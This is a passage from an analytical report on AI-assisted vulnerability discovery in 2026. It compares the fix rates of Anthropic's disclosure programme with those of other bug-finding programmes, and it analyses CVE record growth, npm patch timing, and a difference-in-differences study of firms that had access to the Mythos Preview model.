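VulnCheck's other work also supports a count of more than 217 fixes. Its researcher Garrity has found 442 CVE records that credit Anthropic, and projects usually publish a CVE record when they release the fix. He rightly presented this as evidence that the ledger is incomplete, but an incomplete ledger is a poor basis for calling the number of fixes a "staggering failure".

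The dashboard's 629 is therefore the better figure, though it could be too low or too high. Anthropic may still be missing fixes that maintainers released without an advisory, and a fix that followed its report may have been a response to somebody else's. Garrity found several ledger entries in which the patch was older than the report. He also mentions a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it.

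According to VulnCheck, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. The lag probably also explains this difference.

VulnCheck has a stronger case on duplicates. The ledger listed two in September and over 1,600 in November. Anthropic explains that it found many of its reported findings repeated others of its own, and stopped counting them. Its count of unchecked reports sent fell from nearly 5,000 in October to 3,225 on the November dashboard. The drop is about as large as the number of duplicates, which suggests that roughly a third of the unchecked reports repeated something Anthropic had also sent. Maintainers had still received those reports, and adding them back would lower the share fixed from 12% to about 9%.

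VulnCheck thinks the duplicates and withdrawals also cast doubt on the 94.2% true positive rate. That doesn't quite follow, because Anthropic's definition counts a duplicate of a real bug as valid. VulnCheck also cites an early count at cURL, in which the maintainers had decided that 19 of 34 findings weren't vulnerabilities. That argument has the same problem, because most of the findings cURL eventually rejected as vulnerabilities were still real bugs. But VulnCheck is right that maintainers can't tell from the rate how many new and useful reports to expect.

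Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared on 11 November. It had already explained the definitions on its dashboard, but not why the two counts of fixes differ.

The Atlantic Council suggested publishing more aggregate data, including the types of flaw, the cost of finding them and how quickly maintainers respond. This would let outsiders settle many of these disputes without learning where unpatched flaws are.

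### Anthropic compared with other programmes

Whether 12% is low depends on what other programmes achieve. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes, some of which predate the current AI models, and grouped them by how reports reach the code's owner.

| Programme | Date or period | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Built into the owner's work** | | | | |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 2021 | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
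| **Curated reports** | | | | |
| Project Zero | 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| **Bulk reports** | | | | |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 2019–2023 | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, checked by a firm | November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
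| XBOW on HackerOne | June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

(Lbath and colleagues split Anthropic's reports slightly differently from the dashboard, but the totals are the same.)

Big Sleep is Google's AI agent for finding flaws, and Project Zero is the company's team of human researchers. The security firm Trail of Bits runs the Patch the Planet programme. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot use fuzzing rather than language models. OSS-Fuzz, another Google service, continuously tests important open-source projects, and syzbot does the same for the Linux kernel.

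Before the surge in AI-found flaws, kernel developers fixed about a quarter of syzbot's reports within 90 days, the same share as for Patch the Planet and for Anthropic's checked reports. Syzbot was therefore already finding more bugs than people fixed, but by 2026 many more projects were receiving such machine-generated reports.

OSS-Fuzz sent almost 24,000 reports, far more than any other programme in the table, and developers fixed 71% of them within 90 days. Sending many automated reports therefore doesn't always lead to a low share fixed. Projects that use OSS-Fuzz have made it part of their own testing, so their developers expect its reports.

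Users benefit from the number of vulnerabilities that projects fix, and by that measure the bulk programmes have done more, even with a lower share fixed. Big Sleep's 94% amounts to 82 fixes, while Anthropic's 12% amounts to 629.

Maintainers received about one report for every Big Sleep fix, four for every fix from Anthropic's checked reports, and nearly twenty for every fix from the reports Anthropic sent directly. Pesoli and colleagues propose measuring accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. The curated programmes probably do much better on that measure, but nobody has published the hours maintainers spent.

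### Does bulk sending cause the low shares?

Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in targets, validity, severity and age, so the way a report is sent can't explain the whole gap.

The gap between curated and bulk reports depends heavily on how Anthropic's programme is classified, and that classification is open to question. Lbath and colleagues count Anthropic's 1,871 checked reports as bulk, although a security firm had reproduced each one, rated its severity and written it up, which is close to the usual meaning of a curated report. The share fixed across the three curated programmes is 89%, but it falls to 39% if Anthropic's reports are included.

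Comparing Anthropic's reports with each other avoids some of these problems, since they came from one company and a similar set of models. Maintainers fixed 25% of the checked reports and 5% of the unchecked ones. Checking may well have helped, but other explanations are possible.

Report age could explain much of why maintainers had fixed only 25% of the checked reports, since three-quarters of these went out after 22 May and left less time for a fix. It can't explain the 5% for unchecked reports. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of these by 22 May, and by November they were all more than five months old. Even if all 165 fixes belonged to this early group, maintainers had fixed only 15% of it. If half the group turned out to be duplicates, the share would still be below 30%.

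**Severity.** Anthropic asks the firms to prioritise high- and critical-severity findings. The model rated only 175 of the 1,129 unchecked reports high or critical, and it tends to overrate severity. Maintainers may sensibly have fixed the most serious flaws and left the rest. This seems the strongest alternative explanation for the 5%. If so, the number of unfixed reports is less alarming than it looks.

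**Validity.** Unchecked reports include more false ones, which can't lead to fixes because the flaws don't exist. But the proportion of false reports may be small. It was only 9% at cURL, and Lbath and colleagues cite a confirmed rate of 97% at wolfSSL. False reports explain even less about the checked group, where experts had confirmed the bugs but three-quarters still had no recorded fix.

**Targets.** Project Zero sent many of its reports to large software companies with their own security staff, whereas Anthropic's went to 680 open-source projects of very different sizes. But paid staff don't guarantee that a report leads to a fix. XBOW, an AI system, sent its reports to bug bounty programmes, many of them run by companies, and the share fixed was also low, at 12%. The programmes had judged 72% of its closed reports to be genuine.

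KIberblick's publisher runs a small AI search that reported 120 findings to 15 projects, an average of eight each. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the findings. Anthropic's average is 7.5 per project, so the programmes differ less on this measure than the word "bulk" implies, although a few projects could have received hundreds of Anthropic's reports. KIberblick attributes its publisher's result to checking every finding and sending a reproducible demonstration with each report. This is plausible, but the publisher is judging its own work, and KIberblick doesn't give the projects' size or the flaws' severity.

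Whether maintainers asked for the reports doesn't explain the differences in fix rates either. At least some of those who got unchecked findings had asked for them, much like projects that sign up for OSS-Fuzz, and the share fixed was still very low. Maintainers can want to see every finding without having time to act on them all. But cURL had also signed up, and it dealt with most of its findings within two weeks.

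Sending reports in bulk probably lowers the share that get fixed, mainly because it leaves more of the checking to maintainers, but the effect is much smaller than the raw difference between 94% and 5%. A fairer test would compare the share fixed 90 days after sending, among reports of the same severity sent to the same projects. Anthropic has the dates and severity ratings needed for most of this, and could publish the result without naming any projects.

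### A pilot that sent 99 reports

GitHub and Microsoft tried a much stricter filter in a pilot codenamed MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot began with thousands of unsorted AI findings. After checking them, the two companies were left with 99 reports, which went privately to six open-source projects.

If "thousands" means at least 2,000, no more than one finding in twenty reached a maintainer. Anthropic had sent maintainers about one in seven of its candidates by November. The six projects still received an average of 16 or 17 reports each, twice Anthropic's average, so even strict filtering can leave a small team with a lot of work.

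The pilot's main published result is this reduction. It shows that a sender can do most of the sorting, as Pesoli and colleagues recommend. It doesn't show how many real flaws the filter discarded, how many of the 99 reports led to a released fix, or how long those fixes took. Comparing the pilot with Big Sleep or Patch the Planet would require the last two figures.

### Owners who scan their own code

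Fix counts can be much higher when the people who run the scan also own the code. According to Anthropic, Mozilla's tests of Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 led it to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities, more than ten times its total for Firefox 148, which it had searched with Claude Opus 4.6. That single release contained nearly three times as many fixes as Anthropic had recorded for all 281 open-source projects on its dashboard in May.

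Lbath and colleagues report that Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft each shipped many times more fixes after scanning their own code. Microsoft's October release fixed over 1,400 flaws, more than the company had fixed in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

Other companies reported similar jumps. The network company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical severity, and its team judged the false alarm rate better than human testers'. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, though an "issue" may be much less serious than a vulnerability.

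Customers of Claude Security, a tool that Anthropic sells for scanning and repairing code, used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks. Anthropic attributed the contrast with open source largely to the fact that businesses were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

Owners can also start a scan when they have people free to deal with the results, stop it when they don't, and remove duplicates before anyone sees them. They don't need to persuade an outsider that a bug matters or agree with them on a publication date.

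Epoch AI found that disclosures of high- and critical-severity flaws by 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. It warned that higher spending on searches may explain much of the increase. A volunteer project that received the same model but no money for staff might find many more flaws without fixing many more.

The owners, however, report how many flaws they have fixed, but usually not how many they have found and not yet fixed. By May, Glasswing's partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in their software, but Anthropic gave no total for how many they had repaired. A company can ship ten times as many fixes as before and still fall behind if its scans find twenty times as many flaws. The share of flaws that Microsoft or Chrome has fixed therefore cannot be compared with Anthropic's 12%.

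The figures show that some teams can raise their output of fixes very quickly, even when the code is open source. Firefox is open source, and so is most of the code in Chrome, but Mozilla and Google pay people to maintain that code.

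## Observation at scale: what public vulnerability records show

The public CVE list covers disclosed flaws from every finder, while a discovery programme's ledger covers only the flaws that one finder reported. The list includes commercial software as well as open source, and it goes back far enough to compare 2026 with earlier years. It leaves out most flaws still under embargo, so it probably omits most of the thousands of reports for which Anthropic had recorded no fix.

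Lbath and colleagues analysed the public list of vulnerability records as of 31 October 2026, when it held 304,028 records published since 2018. Several hundred issuers, including Microsoft, GitHub and the Linux kernel project, can add records. Each record names its issuer, and many also give the type of flaw, a severity score and the finder. The list doesn't include the date on which someone first reported a flaw, so Lbath and colleagues used other sources to measure how long fixes took.

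### More records, more finders, higher severity

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Share of credits going to first-time finders | 51% | 70% |
| Share of scored records rated critical or high | 46% | 56% (July to October) |

The monthly count of public vulnerability records nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The count rose for every class of vulnerability, and about two thirds of the largest issuers published more than before. But two thirds of the increase came from six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft.

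The number of records that vendors and projects issued for their own software grew 2.8-fold, having never grown more than 1.3-fold in any year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty programmes, grew only 1.6-fold, although they had been growing faster than owners' records since 2022. Lbath and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that code owners have gained the most from AI discovery so far. The large numbers of fixes at Mozilla and Microsoft fit this interpretation. However, a hosting service such as GitHub probably counts as an owner under the study's definition, even though its records describe other people's projects.

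A vulnerability record usually appears along with the fix, so the count of records is partly a count of repairs. The rise in records therefore does not mean an equal rise in unrepaired flaws, and these figures suggest that repair sped up a great deal too.

The new finders match what maintainers said about reports from strangers. Only 43% of the 2026 records credit anybody, but 70% of those credits went to people or organisations that no earlier record since 2018 had named. This share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025. (A finder here is a name in a credit line, so someone who uses two names counts twice.)

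Severity is harder to interpret. Records count as serious here if they are rated critical or high, which means a score of at least 7 on the usual ten-point scale. If records without a score resemble the others, the shares in the table and the monthly counts imply about five times as many serious records in October 2026 as in an average month of 2025. When Lbath and colleagues held the mix of issuers at its 2025 level, the serious share still rose, from 38% in 2023 to 42%, 46% and then 57%. So the rise began before the surge, and a change in who issues records can't explain it.

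The same issuers could still have started giving higher severity scores to similar flaws. Many reports now include a severity rating written by an AI model, and experts downgraded 31% of the real flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Records that name an AI finder also did not have higher severity scores than other records from the same issuers.

Trend Micro (2026), a security company, reported that the share of flaws rated critical had roughly halved as the total grew. That share leaves out the much larger group rated high, so it can fall even if the combined share of critical and high flaws does not.

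### Time to fix at companies

If repairs were falling behind, fixes should be taking longer. Lbath and colleagues checked for this in advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that buys flaws from researchers, reports them to vendors and gives the vendors 120 days to release a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of the programme's 14,738 advisories, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

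This is the best evidence against the idea that AI has made everyone slower at fixing flaws. The sampled advisories, none of which credits an AI system, suggest that ordinary reports did not wait longer while vendors dealt with a flood of others.

The latest quarter may be an exception. Its median was 148 days, the highest in the series, but it covers only six weeks and 28 fixed cases, so a few slow vendors could explain the high median.

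Lbath and colleagues group the cases by the date of the fix, and a typical fix takes over three months. Most fixes released before late July therefore address vulnerabilities reported before Mythos Preview launched. In the latest quarter, the typical case reached its vendor between early May and mid-June. The 2026 median thus reflects the period before the surge at least as much as the surge itself, and it will take another two or three quarters to see whether the 148-day figure was a fluke.

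The deadline might also hide some strain on vendors. The medians are just below 120 days, as one would expect if many vendors plan their work around the deadline. A vendor that does this could take on many more reports and still deliver on time, until it ran out of people and the median jumped.

Chrome's developers have become faster at fixing vulnerabilities reported by outsiders. The median time to fix them was 50 days between 2020 and 2023, 44 days in 2025, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Meanwhile, the developers' workload was growing quickly. In *The First CVE Wave*, Garrity put the rise in Chrome's disclosures at 563% for the year to May.

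Reports to Chrome that name an AI finder took only 16 to 26 days to fix. They may have included better evidence or described flaws that the team considered more urgent. Part of the difference could also be due to timing, because most AI reports are recent and the ones that will take half a year to fix aren't in the data yet.

### Patches for Node.js packages

Chrome has paid maintainers, but the packages on npm, a public repository of JavaScript code, are closer to the projects that the April warning was about. Developers use these packages in programs that run on Node.js, which executes JavaScript on servers.

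For *x.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) collected 1,738 advisories on npm packages up to July 2026. The advisories covered four kinds of flaw, including ones that let an attacker run commands or reach files outside a permitted folder. The researchers obtained an exploit for most of the advisories, using an AI agent to write one if nobody had published one. They ran each exploit on the vulnerable version of the package and, where they could find one, on a patched version. Their study of trends uses the 1,397 advisories whose exploit worked and passed a check for cheating.

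| Year of the advisory | No recorded patch | Median time from patch to advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2018 | 70% | 162 days |
| 2021 | 44% | 64 days |
| 2026, to July | 6% | 1 to 5 days (every year since 2023) |

In 2026, 90% of patches came out in the 30 days before the advisory. Users who read an advisory now nearly always find a patch available, whereas in 2021 they often found none. Coordinated disclosure between finders and maintainers would produce this short gap.

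But the gap starts when the patch comes out, so it doesn't measure time to fix. If a maintainer left a report untouched for a year and then published the patch and the advisory on the same day, the gap would be zero.

The count of missing patches has a similar problem. Maintainers often create a GitHub advisory while they are already preparing the fix, according to Help Net Security's *In GitHub's advisory pipeline, some advisories move faster than others*. A report that nobody acts on may never become an advisory. Afonso and colleagues also dropped most advisories that GitHub's staff had not reviewed. The 6% could therefore stay low even as the number of ignored private reports grows.

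A recorded patch doesn't always fix the vulnerability either. In 94 cases, the exploit still worked on the version that was supposed to be safe. Some of those advisories may name the wrong version. For two packages, however, the exploit also worked on the latest release, which every advisory listed as unaffected. One package had more than 980,000 weekly downloads and the other more than 500,000.

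### What a median over fixed cases leaves out

The Zero Day Initiative and Chrome medians include only flaws that were fixed, so they can stay the same even when more reports go unfixed. For example, a hypothetical project receives ten reports in its first year and fixes eight, with a median time of 13 days. In its second year it receives fifty, fixes ten with the same median, and never fixes the other 40.

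| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 10 | 50 |
| Fixed | 8 | 10 |
| Not fixed | 2 | 40 |
| Median time to fix, fixed cases only | 13 days | 13 days |
| Median wait, all reports | 14.5 days | None yet, since most are still open |

The usual median doesn't move at all, although the project has gone from fixing most of its reports to fixing a fifth.

GNOME, a Linux desktop environment made up of many separately maintained projects, works much like this. Michael Catanzaro, who tracked its security reports for almost six years, wrote in a July announcement from GNOME (2026) that nearly all maintainers either fix a flaw within one to three weeks or don't fix it at all. Unfixed reports became public after 90 days. Since maintainers hardly used most of that time, Catanzaro cut the limit to 30 days for reports from August onwards.

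GNOME's median time to fix, counting only fixed cases, would therefore be a few weeks at most, and would probably stay there no matter how many reports its maintainers left unfixed. Catanzaro doesn't give the share of reports they never fixed, which would be the more useful figure.

Some of the delay also comes before anyone starts on a fix. GNOME's bug bounty programme received 122 reports in the first eight weeks of 2026, compared with 150 in all of 2025, and then closed. According to GNOME's *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (2026), Catanzaro did not finish judging the February reports until September, even though professional triagers had looked at them first. A maintainer who saw only the final verdict and a quick fix would not know that the report had waited seven months.

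A surge in reports can even lower the median time to fix. Suppose half of a project's flaws take 10 days to fix and half take 200. Three months after reports suddenly increase, only the 10-day flaws among the new reports have been fixed. The median for fixed flaws drops, and the project appears to have sped up even though its pace hasn't changed.

Statisticians can avoid this by keeping open reports in the calculation and counting each as taking at least as long as it has waited so far. That requires the date of every report, including the open ones, and few volunteer projects publish these dates.

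The Zero Day Initiative's figures are also limited because many of its cases concern commercial vendors, which have paid security staff and a public deadline to meet. Its flat median is decent evidence that such companies have kept up, at least on the flaws they fix and until about mid-2026. For volunteers, the share of flaws fixed by a given date is more informative, and for Anthropic's reports it was 12%.

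### How much of the rise is due to AI

In 2025, 268 records credited an AI finder, compared with 2,290 between January and October 2026. These records made up between 2.4% and 2.8% of the list in every quarter of 2026. Lbath and colleagues treat this as a minimum, because most records name no tool and more than half name no finder. Maintainers' impressions suggest that AI use is much more common. Stenberg thought almost every report to cURL involved AI, and Catanzaro called reports without it "moderately unusual".

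The whole CVE list grew by 21% in 2025, according to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. As a rough baseline, another 21% would have meant about 48,000 records by October 2026. The actual total exceeded that by about 42,000, which is just under half of all records in that total. AI could account for more than this excess if it has also replaced manual searching, or for less if issuers have changed how they keep records.

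Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, argued in May that the growth in CVE records didn't mean software had suddenly become less secure. From January to April, issuers published 20,293 records, 46% more than the February forecast by FIRST, an association of security response teams. Two issuers accounted for nearly all of the excess. GitHub's count rose from 785 records to 4,313, which Gamblin attributed to a bigger team and a campaign to give CVE identifiers to old advisories that lacked them. The count for VulnCheck, which takes on flaws that no other issuer has claimed, rose from 26 to 837. Gamblin concluded that growth should level off once GitHub had worked through its old advisories.

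GitHub's own account fits this explanation poorly, because old advisories without an identifier would not cause a wave of new private reports. *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (GitHub, 2026) shows private vulnerability reports on the site rising from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. Requests for CVE identifiers reached almost 4,000 in May, nearly ten times the number a year earlier, and GitHub granted 91–94% of requests throughout the surge.

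A single company's large scan would not explain it either. In an April blog post that Cyber Daily quotes, a GitHub manager wrote that the number of people reporting flaws had more than doubled, and that none of them accounted for more than about 3% of the reports.

Some of this growth may still come from administrative factors. More than 1.7 million GitHub repositories have now enabled private reporting, which people can't use until a repository turns it on. GitHub's reviewers were also overloaded, so the monthly counts partly depend on how quickly they process advisories. From mid-April they often missed their own publication targets. Processing an advisory came to take about a week, and later several weeks in many cases.

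Gamblin's forecast then proved too low, although his argument suggested it would be too high. He expected 65,632 records for the whole year and 5,784 in October. Issuers passed the yearly figure well before November, and they published almost three times as many records in October as he expected. The monthly average rose from about 5,100 records before May to roughly 11,600 after it. Filling in old identifiers explains the early months fairly well, but it can't easily explain why Oracle, Chrome and Microsoft published so many more records for their own products.

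Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood*, from the middle of the year, statistically tested each of the 100 most prolific issuers and found that growth had measurably sped up at only 24 of them in the previous 18 months. Growth across the whole list had already sped up in October 2022, before AI models could find many flaws. These results don't really contradict the finding that two thirds of large issuers published more in 2026, since an issuer can publish more without growing faster than before. The test also came too early to include the steepest months.

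According to APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), FIRST's June update attributed the rise in CVEs to a mix of causes, including AI discovery, issuers clearing their backlogs and the growth of GitHub's advisories.

GNOME is a single-project example of this mixture. By Catanzaro's figures, it had 37 CVE records for flaws reported in 2024, 97 for 2025 and 141 for roughly the first eight months of 2026. In the October GNOME post, Catanzaro called AI the "primary cause" but added that maintainers had also become a little better at flagging security bugs. The records existed only because Catanzaro requested them. Catanzaro expects the number to drop drastically because nobody volunteered to take over that job this autumn.

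CVE records can also miss AI's effect. WebKitGTK, a browser engine for Linux, went from 66 records in 2025 to 305 by September, entirely because of AI analysis of two graphics libraries it includes. Outside those libraries, the count fell, although WebKit's own code received many more security fixes this year. Apple rarely requests a record for a flaw that WebKit's developers find themselves.

AI is probably the main reason for the growth since the spring, given how many separate sources sped up at about the same time. It is unclear how much of the growth came from Mythos Preview or GPT-5.4-Cyber, because the list was already 28% above forecast in January and many people had access to other capable models by summer.

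### Old flaws, and whether they are running out

Lbath and colleagues also measured each flaw's age, from the release that introduced it to its fix. From July to October 2026, issuers published severe flaws at least ten years old at 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate. This range covers the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases. Outside the kernel, only 2–3% of records can be dated this way, so the figures for other software rest on a small and possibly unrepresentative sample.

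Most of that increase reflects the overall growth in records, but old flaws' share of the dated records also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points.

A large initial batch of old flaws is consistent with both the view that flaws are sparse and the view that they are plentiful, because a new kind of search should first find many that earlier methods missed. The two views differ only about later years.

The records at least rule out that the sweep was nearly finished by October. By Stenberg's test for cURL, reported flaws should get younger as the old ones run out. Across these records they were getting older, and the monthly total was still rising.

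The number of credited finders grew by a factor of 2.6 and the number of records crediting them by 2.1, so the average number of records per finder fell by about a fifth. The large number of beginners is a simpler explanation for this than early depletion, since a beginner with an AI model will often find one flaw and stop.

The npm data suggest that many of the remaining flaws are in packages whose maintainers have already patched a flaw of the same kind. Afonso and colleagues found that such repeats made up at most 10% of advisories in any year up to 2024, 14% in 2025 and 45% in 2026. The 2026 share was 34% without OpenClaw, an AI agent that had 50 of that year's 125 repeats.

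In AI agents and tools, the repeats since 2025 typically came 11 days after the previous advisory. Developers may have been adding new mistakes quickly, or many people may have been examining the same popular code. In other libraries, the typical gap was 2.8 years. Of the 25 repeats in those libraries that came more than a year after the previous advisory, 20 appeared between February and May 2026. Two of these established libraries, handlebars and vm2, each received five advisories within four days, which looks very much like the result of an audit.

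A repeat can involve different code from the first flaw, and some of that code may be new, but the pattern still supports Gaynor's argument for removing whole classes of flaws. The maintainers of these libraries fixed the reported flaw, and years later someone searched the same package and found more of the same kind.

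## A natural experiment: firms with and without access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some firms and withheld it from others. Researchers can compare the two groups to try to separate the model's effect from the other causes of growth in 2026. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) makes this comparison using 177,104 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and October 2026.

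### How the comparison works

The method is called difference in differences. Suppose a company with access disclosed 20 flaws per month before the launch and 60 per month afterwards, while a company without access went from 10 to 12. The second company's disclosures rose by 20%, so the first would probably have reached 24 without the model. Its actual figure of 60 is 2.5 times that, so the estimated effect of access is a 150% rise, compared with the 200% found by looking at the first company alone.

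The two companies can differ in size, but the calculation assumes that they would have grown at the same rate if the model had never existed, which nobody can observe directly.

Mosk's 13 "Glasswing firms" are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. All are large American organisations. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to makers of home routers. Anthropic's terms had barred companies under Chinese control since September 2025, so none of them could join later. The main analysis covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months either side of the launch.

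Mosk also used two other comparison groups. The first was Russian firms, which Anthropic's terms also barred, but they publish so few CVE records that the nine in the sample added only ten vulnerabilities. The second group, 26 large firms from other countries, including Oracle, Intel and Adobe, resembles the Glasswing firms more closely. Mosk ended that comparison in May because some of these firms may have gained access when Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June.

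The main outcome is the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month in a firm's own products, whoever found them.

### Disclosures more than doubled

The Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms', with a 95% interval from 46% to 228%. That is about 36 more per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. This estimate gives small firms as much weight as Microsoft. Using a method that gives large firms more weight, Mosk found that disclosures roughly tripled. Google alone went from 70 a month before the launch to 671 a month between June and September.

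High-impact vulnerabilities, which have above-median scores for the damage they allow, rose by about 150% (66% to 278%). Memory errors, which AI finds most easily because they make a program crash, rose by 90%. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, roughly doubled. The differences between these increases are well within the margin of error, so the data don't show that the model disproportionately found serious flaws. Still, the extra disclosures weren't mostly trivial, unless firms also began to score similar flaws more severely.

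The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22. This suggests that the firms were not publishing old flaws they had held back, because that would have lengthened the median. The evidence is only moderately strong, since a firm that finds a flaw itself may not reserve an identifier until the fix is ready.

The most direct sign that access mattered is the rise in vulnerabilities credited to the firms' own teams, from about 4 per firm per month before access to 32 afterwards. This increase accounts for about a third of the total rise, or two fifths if one includes flaws for which the firm's advisory credits nobody.

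The number of vulnerabilities that outsiders found in the same firms' products also tripled, from 18 to 54 a month. It rose by 92% relative to the number outsiders found in Chinese products. Some of these outsiders may have worked for Anthropic or another Glasswing firm, but independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview. Newcomers accounted for most of the rise. Part of the 120% may therefore reflect a surge in people using ordinary AI tools to search well-known American software, which could have happened without Glasswing.

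### Testing the comparison

| Version of the comparison | Estimated change in disclosures | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese firms, main estimate | +119% | +46% to +228% |
| Allowing the Glasswing firms their own long-term trend | +99% | +32% to +199% |
| Separating the effect of access to Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% | +3% to +158% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, to May 2026 | +40% | −5% to +107% |
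| Pretending the launch came a year earlier | −3% | −21% to +18% |

Anthropic didn't assign access at random. It chose some of the world's largest software producers, which might have pulled ahead of Chinese firms anyway. The false launch date produced no effect, as expected if the method works. Mosk found no statistically significant difference in growth between the groups in the months before early access, but those monthly estimates are imprecise. Over the longer period from January 2024, the Glasswing firms were already growing almost 2% a month faster. Allowing for that trend reduces the estimated effect only modestly. Leaving out any single firm doesn't change the result much, and a test designed for small numbers of treated firms still shows a clear effect.

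**China has different disclosure rules.** Since 2021, vendors there have had to report flaws to a ministry within two days, and the rules restrict what researchers may publish or share abroad. A constant difference doesn't bias the comparison, but tighter rules in April 2026 would have made the Glasswing firms look better. Mosk found no sign that the rules had tightened. Published vulnerabilities in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193 a month, and the share published through independent organisations, which don't need the vendor's cooperation, hardly changed. Any flaws that the authorities kept out of every database would be missing from public data.

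The firms also differ in size. Even the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms averaged only five disclosures a month before the launch. When Mosk used only those 27, the estimated rise was about 90%.

Several partners had used Mythos Preview for weeks before the announcement, and disclosures were already rising in March. The main estimate counts March as a month without access, which, if anything, makes the effect look too small. Mosk used February as the starting point for the month-by-month comparison.

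Chinese firms also lacked access to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. When Mosk separated the effects of the two models, the rise associated with Mythos Preview fell to 63%, and access to Opus 4.6 accounted for another 57%. Mosk correctly writes that the effect of Mythos Preview "remains", but "more than doubled" describes the rise associated with both models together.

Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks had also joined OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme by 16 April, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Mosk's checks don't separate the effect of that programme from the effect of Glasswing. Glasswing also came with usage credits, and Cloudflare found that other leading models, run with the same supporting software, discovered "a fair number" of the bugs that Mythos Preview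 did. The estimate is best read as the combined effect of the models, money and attention that these firms had and Chinese firms didn't.

The comparison with the 26 large firms should deal with some of these problems, since several of those firms had also joined OpenAI's programme. Its estimate is much lower, at 40%, and isn't clearly different from zero. One reason is timing, since even the gap with Chinese firms was only 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second, before widening further.

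Another reason is that some of the 26 already had Mythos Preview. Oracle says its database updates from April 2026 onwards include fixes for flaws identified with the model, and Cloudflare wrote on 18 May that it had received an invitation a few weeks earlier. Mosk treats both as having no access until June. They may have been among the more than 40 unnamed organisations that Anthropic admitted at the launch. Counting firms that have the model as firms without it will make its effect look too small.

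### Reported flaws got fixed as fast as before

If human work had become the bottleneck, fixes should have slowed at the firms with the most new findings. Mosk tested this with 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative reported to 116 vendors between October 2025 and June 2026. The Glasswing firms' time to fix fell by 28% relative to other vendors, with an interval from a 54% fall to a 13% rise. A large slowdown is unlikely, at least for flaws that the firms fixed. This comparison is better than a plain median because it compares each firm with others that received reports in the same month and had equally long to fix the flaws.

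The share fixed within 90 days would be more informative, but its estimated rise of 13 percentage points, give or take about 42, is too imprecise to be useful.

Mosk also checked how quickly the Linux distributions Debian, Ubuntu, Red Hat and SUSE passed on fixes for flaws in the Glasswing firms' software. The median time stayed at one day. The share of flaws fixed within 90 days, initially 83%, may have fallen slightly, but probably by no more than 11 percentage points. Some of this work is done in open-source projects, but most of it is packaging fixes that others have already written.

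These measures exclude flaws that remain secret. Glasswing's partners, about 50 organisations, had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities by late May, while Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across 13 firms. The figures cover different groups, but the gap is wide enough that many findings were probably still waiting for a fix. Mosk acknowledges that the capacity to fix flaws may be the bottleneck.

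Open-source projects had a similar pattern in May. Anthropic wrote that serious bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, although most of those the company had reported were still unpatched.

### Outside researchers moved to other code

Outside researchers find many of the flaws in large companies' software and earn bug bounties for them. Mosk followed 7,237 such researchers credited with at least one vulnerability in 2024, and measured how much of their work that year concerned the Glasswing firms' products. If those firms now found the easy flaws themselves, researchers who specialised in the firms' code should have been hurt most.

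After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported an estimated 57% fewer vulnerabilities in that code than expected from the record of researchers with no such specialisation. They reported about two and a half times as many as expected in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Both estimates are imprecise, with intervals from 7% to 80% fewer and from 1.1 to 5.3 times as many. Researchers were as likely as before to report a vulnerability in a given month, so they didn't appear to be giving up.

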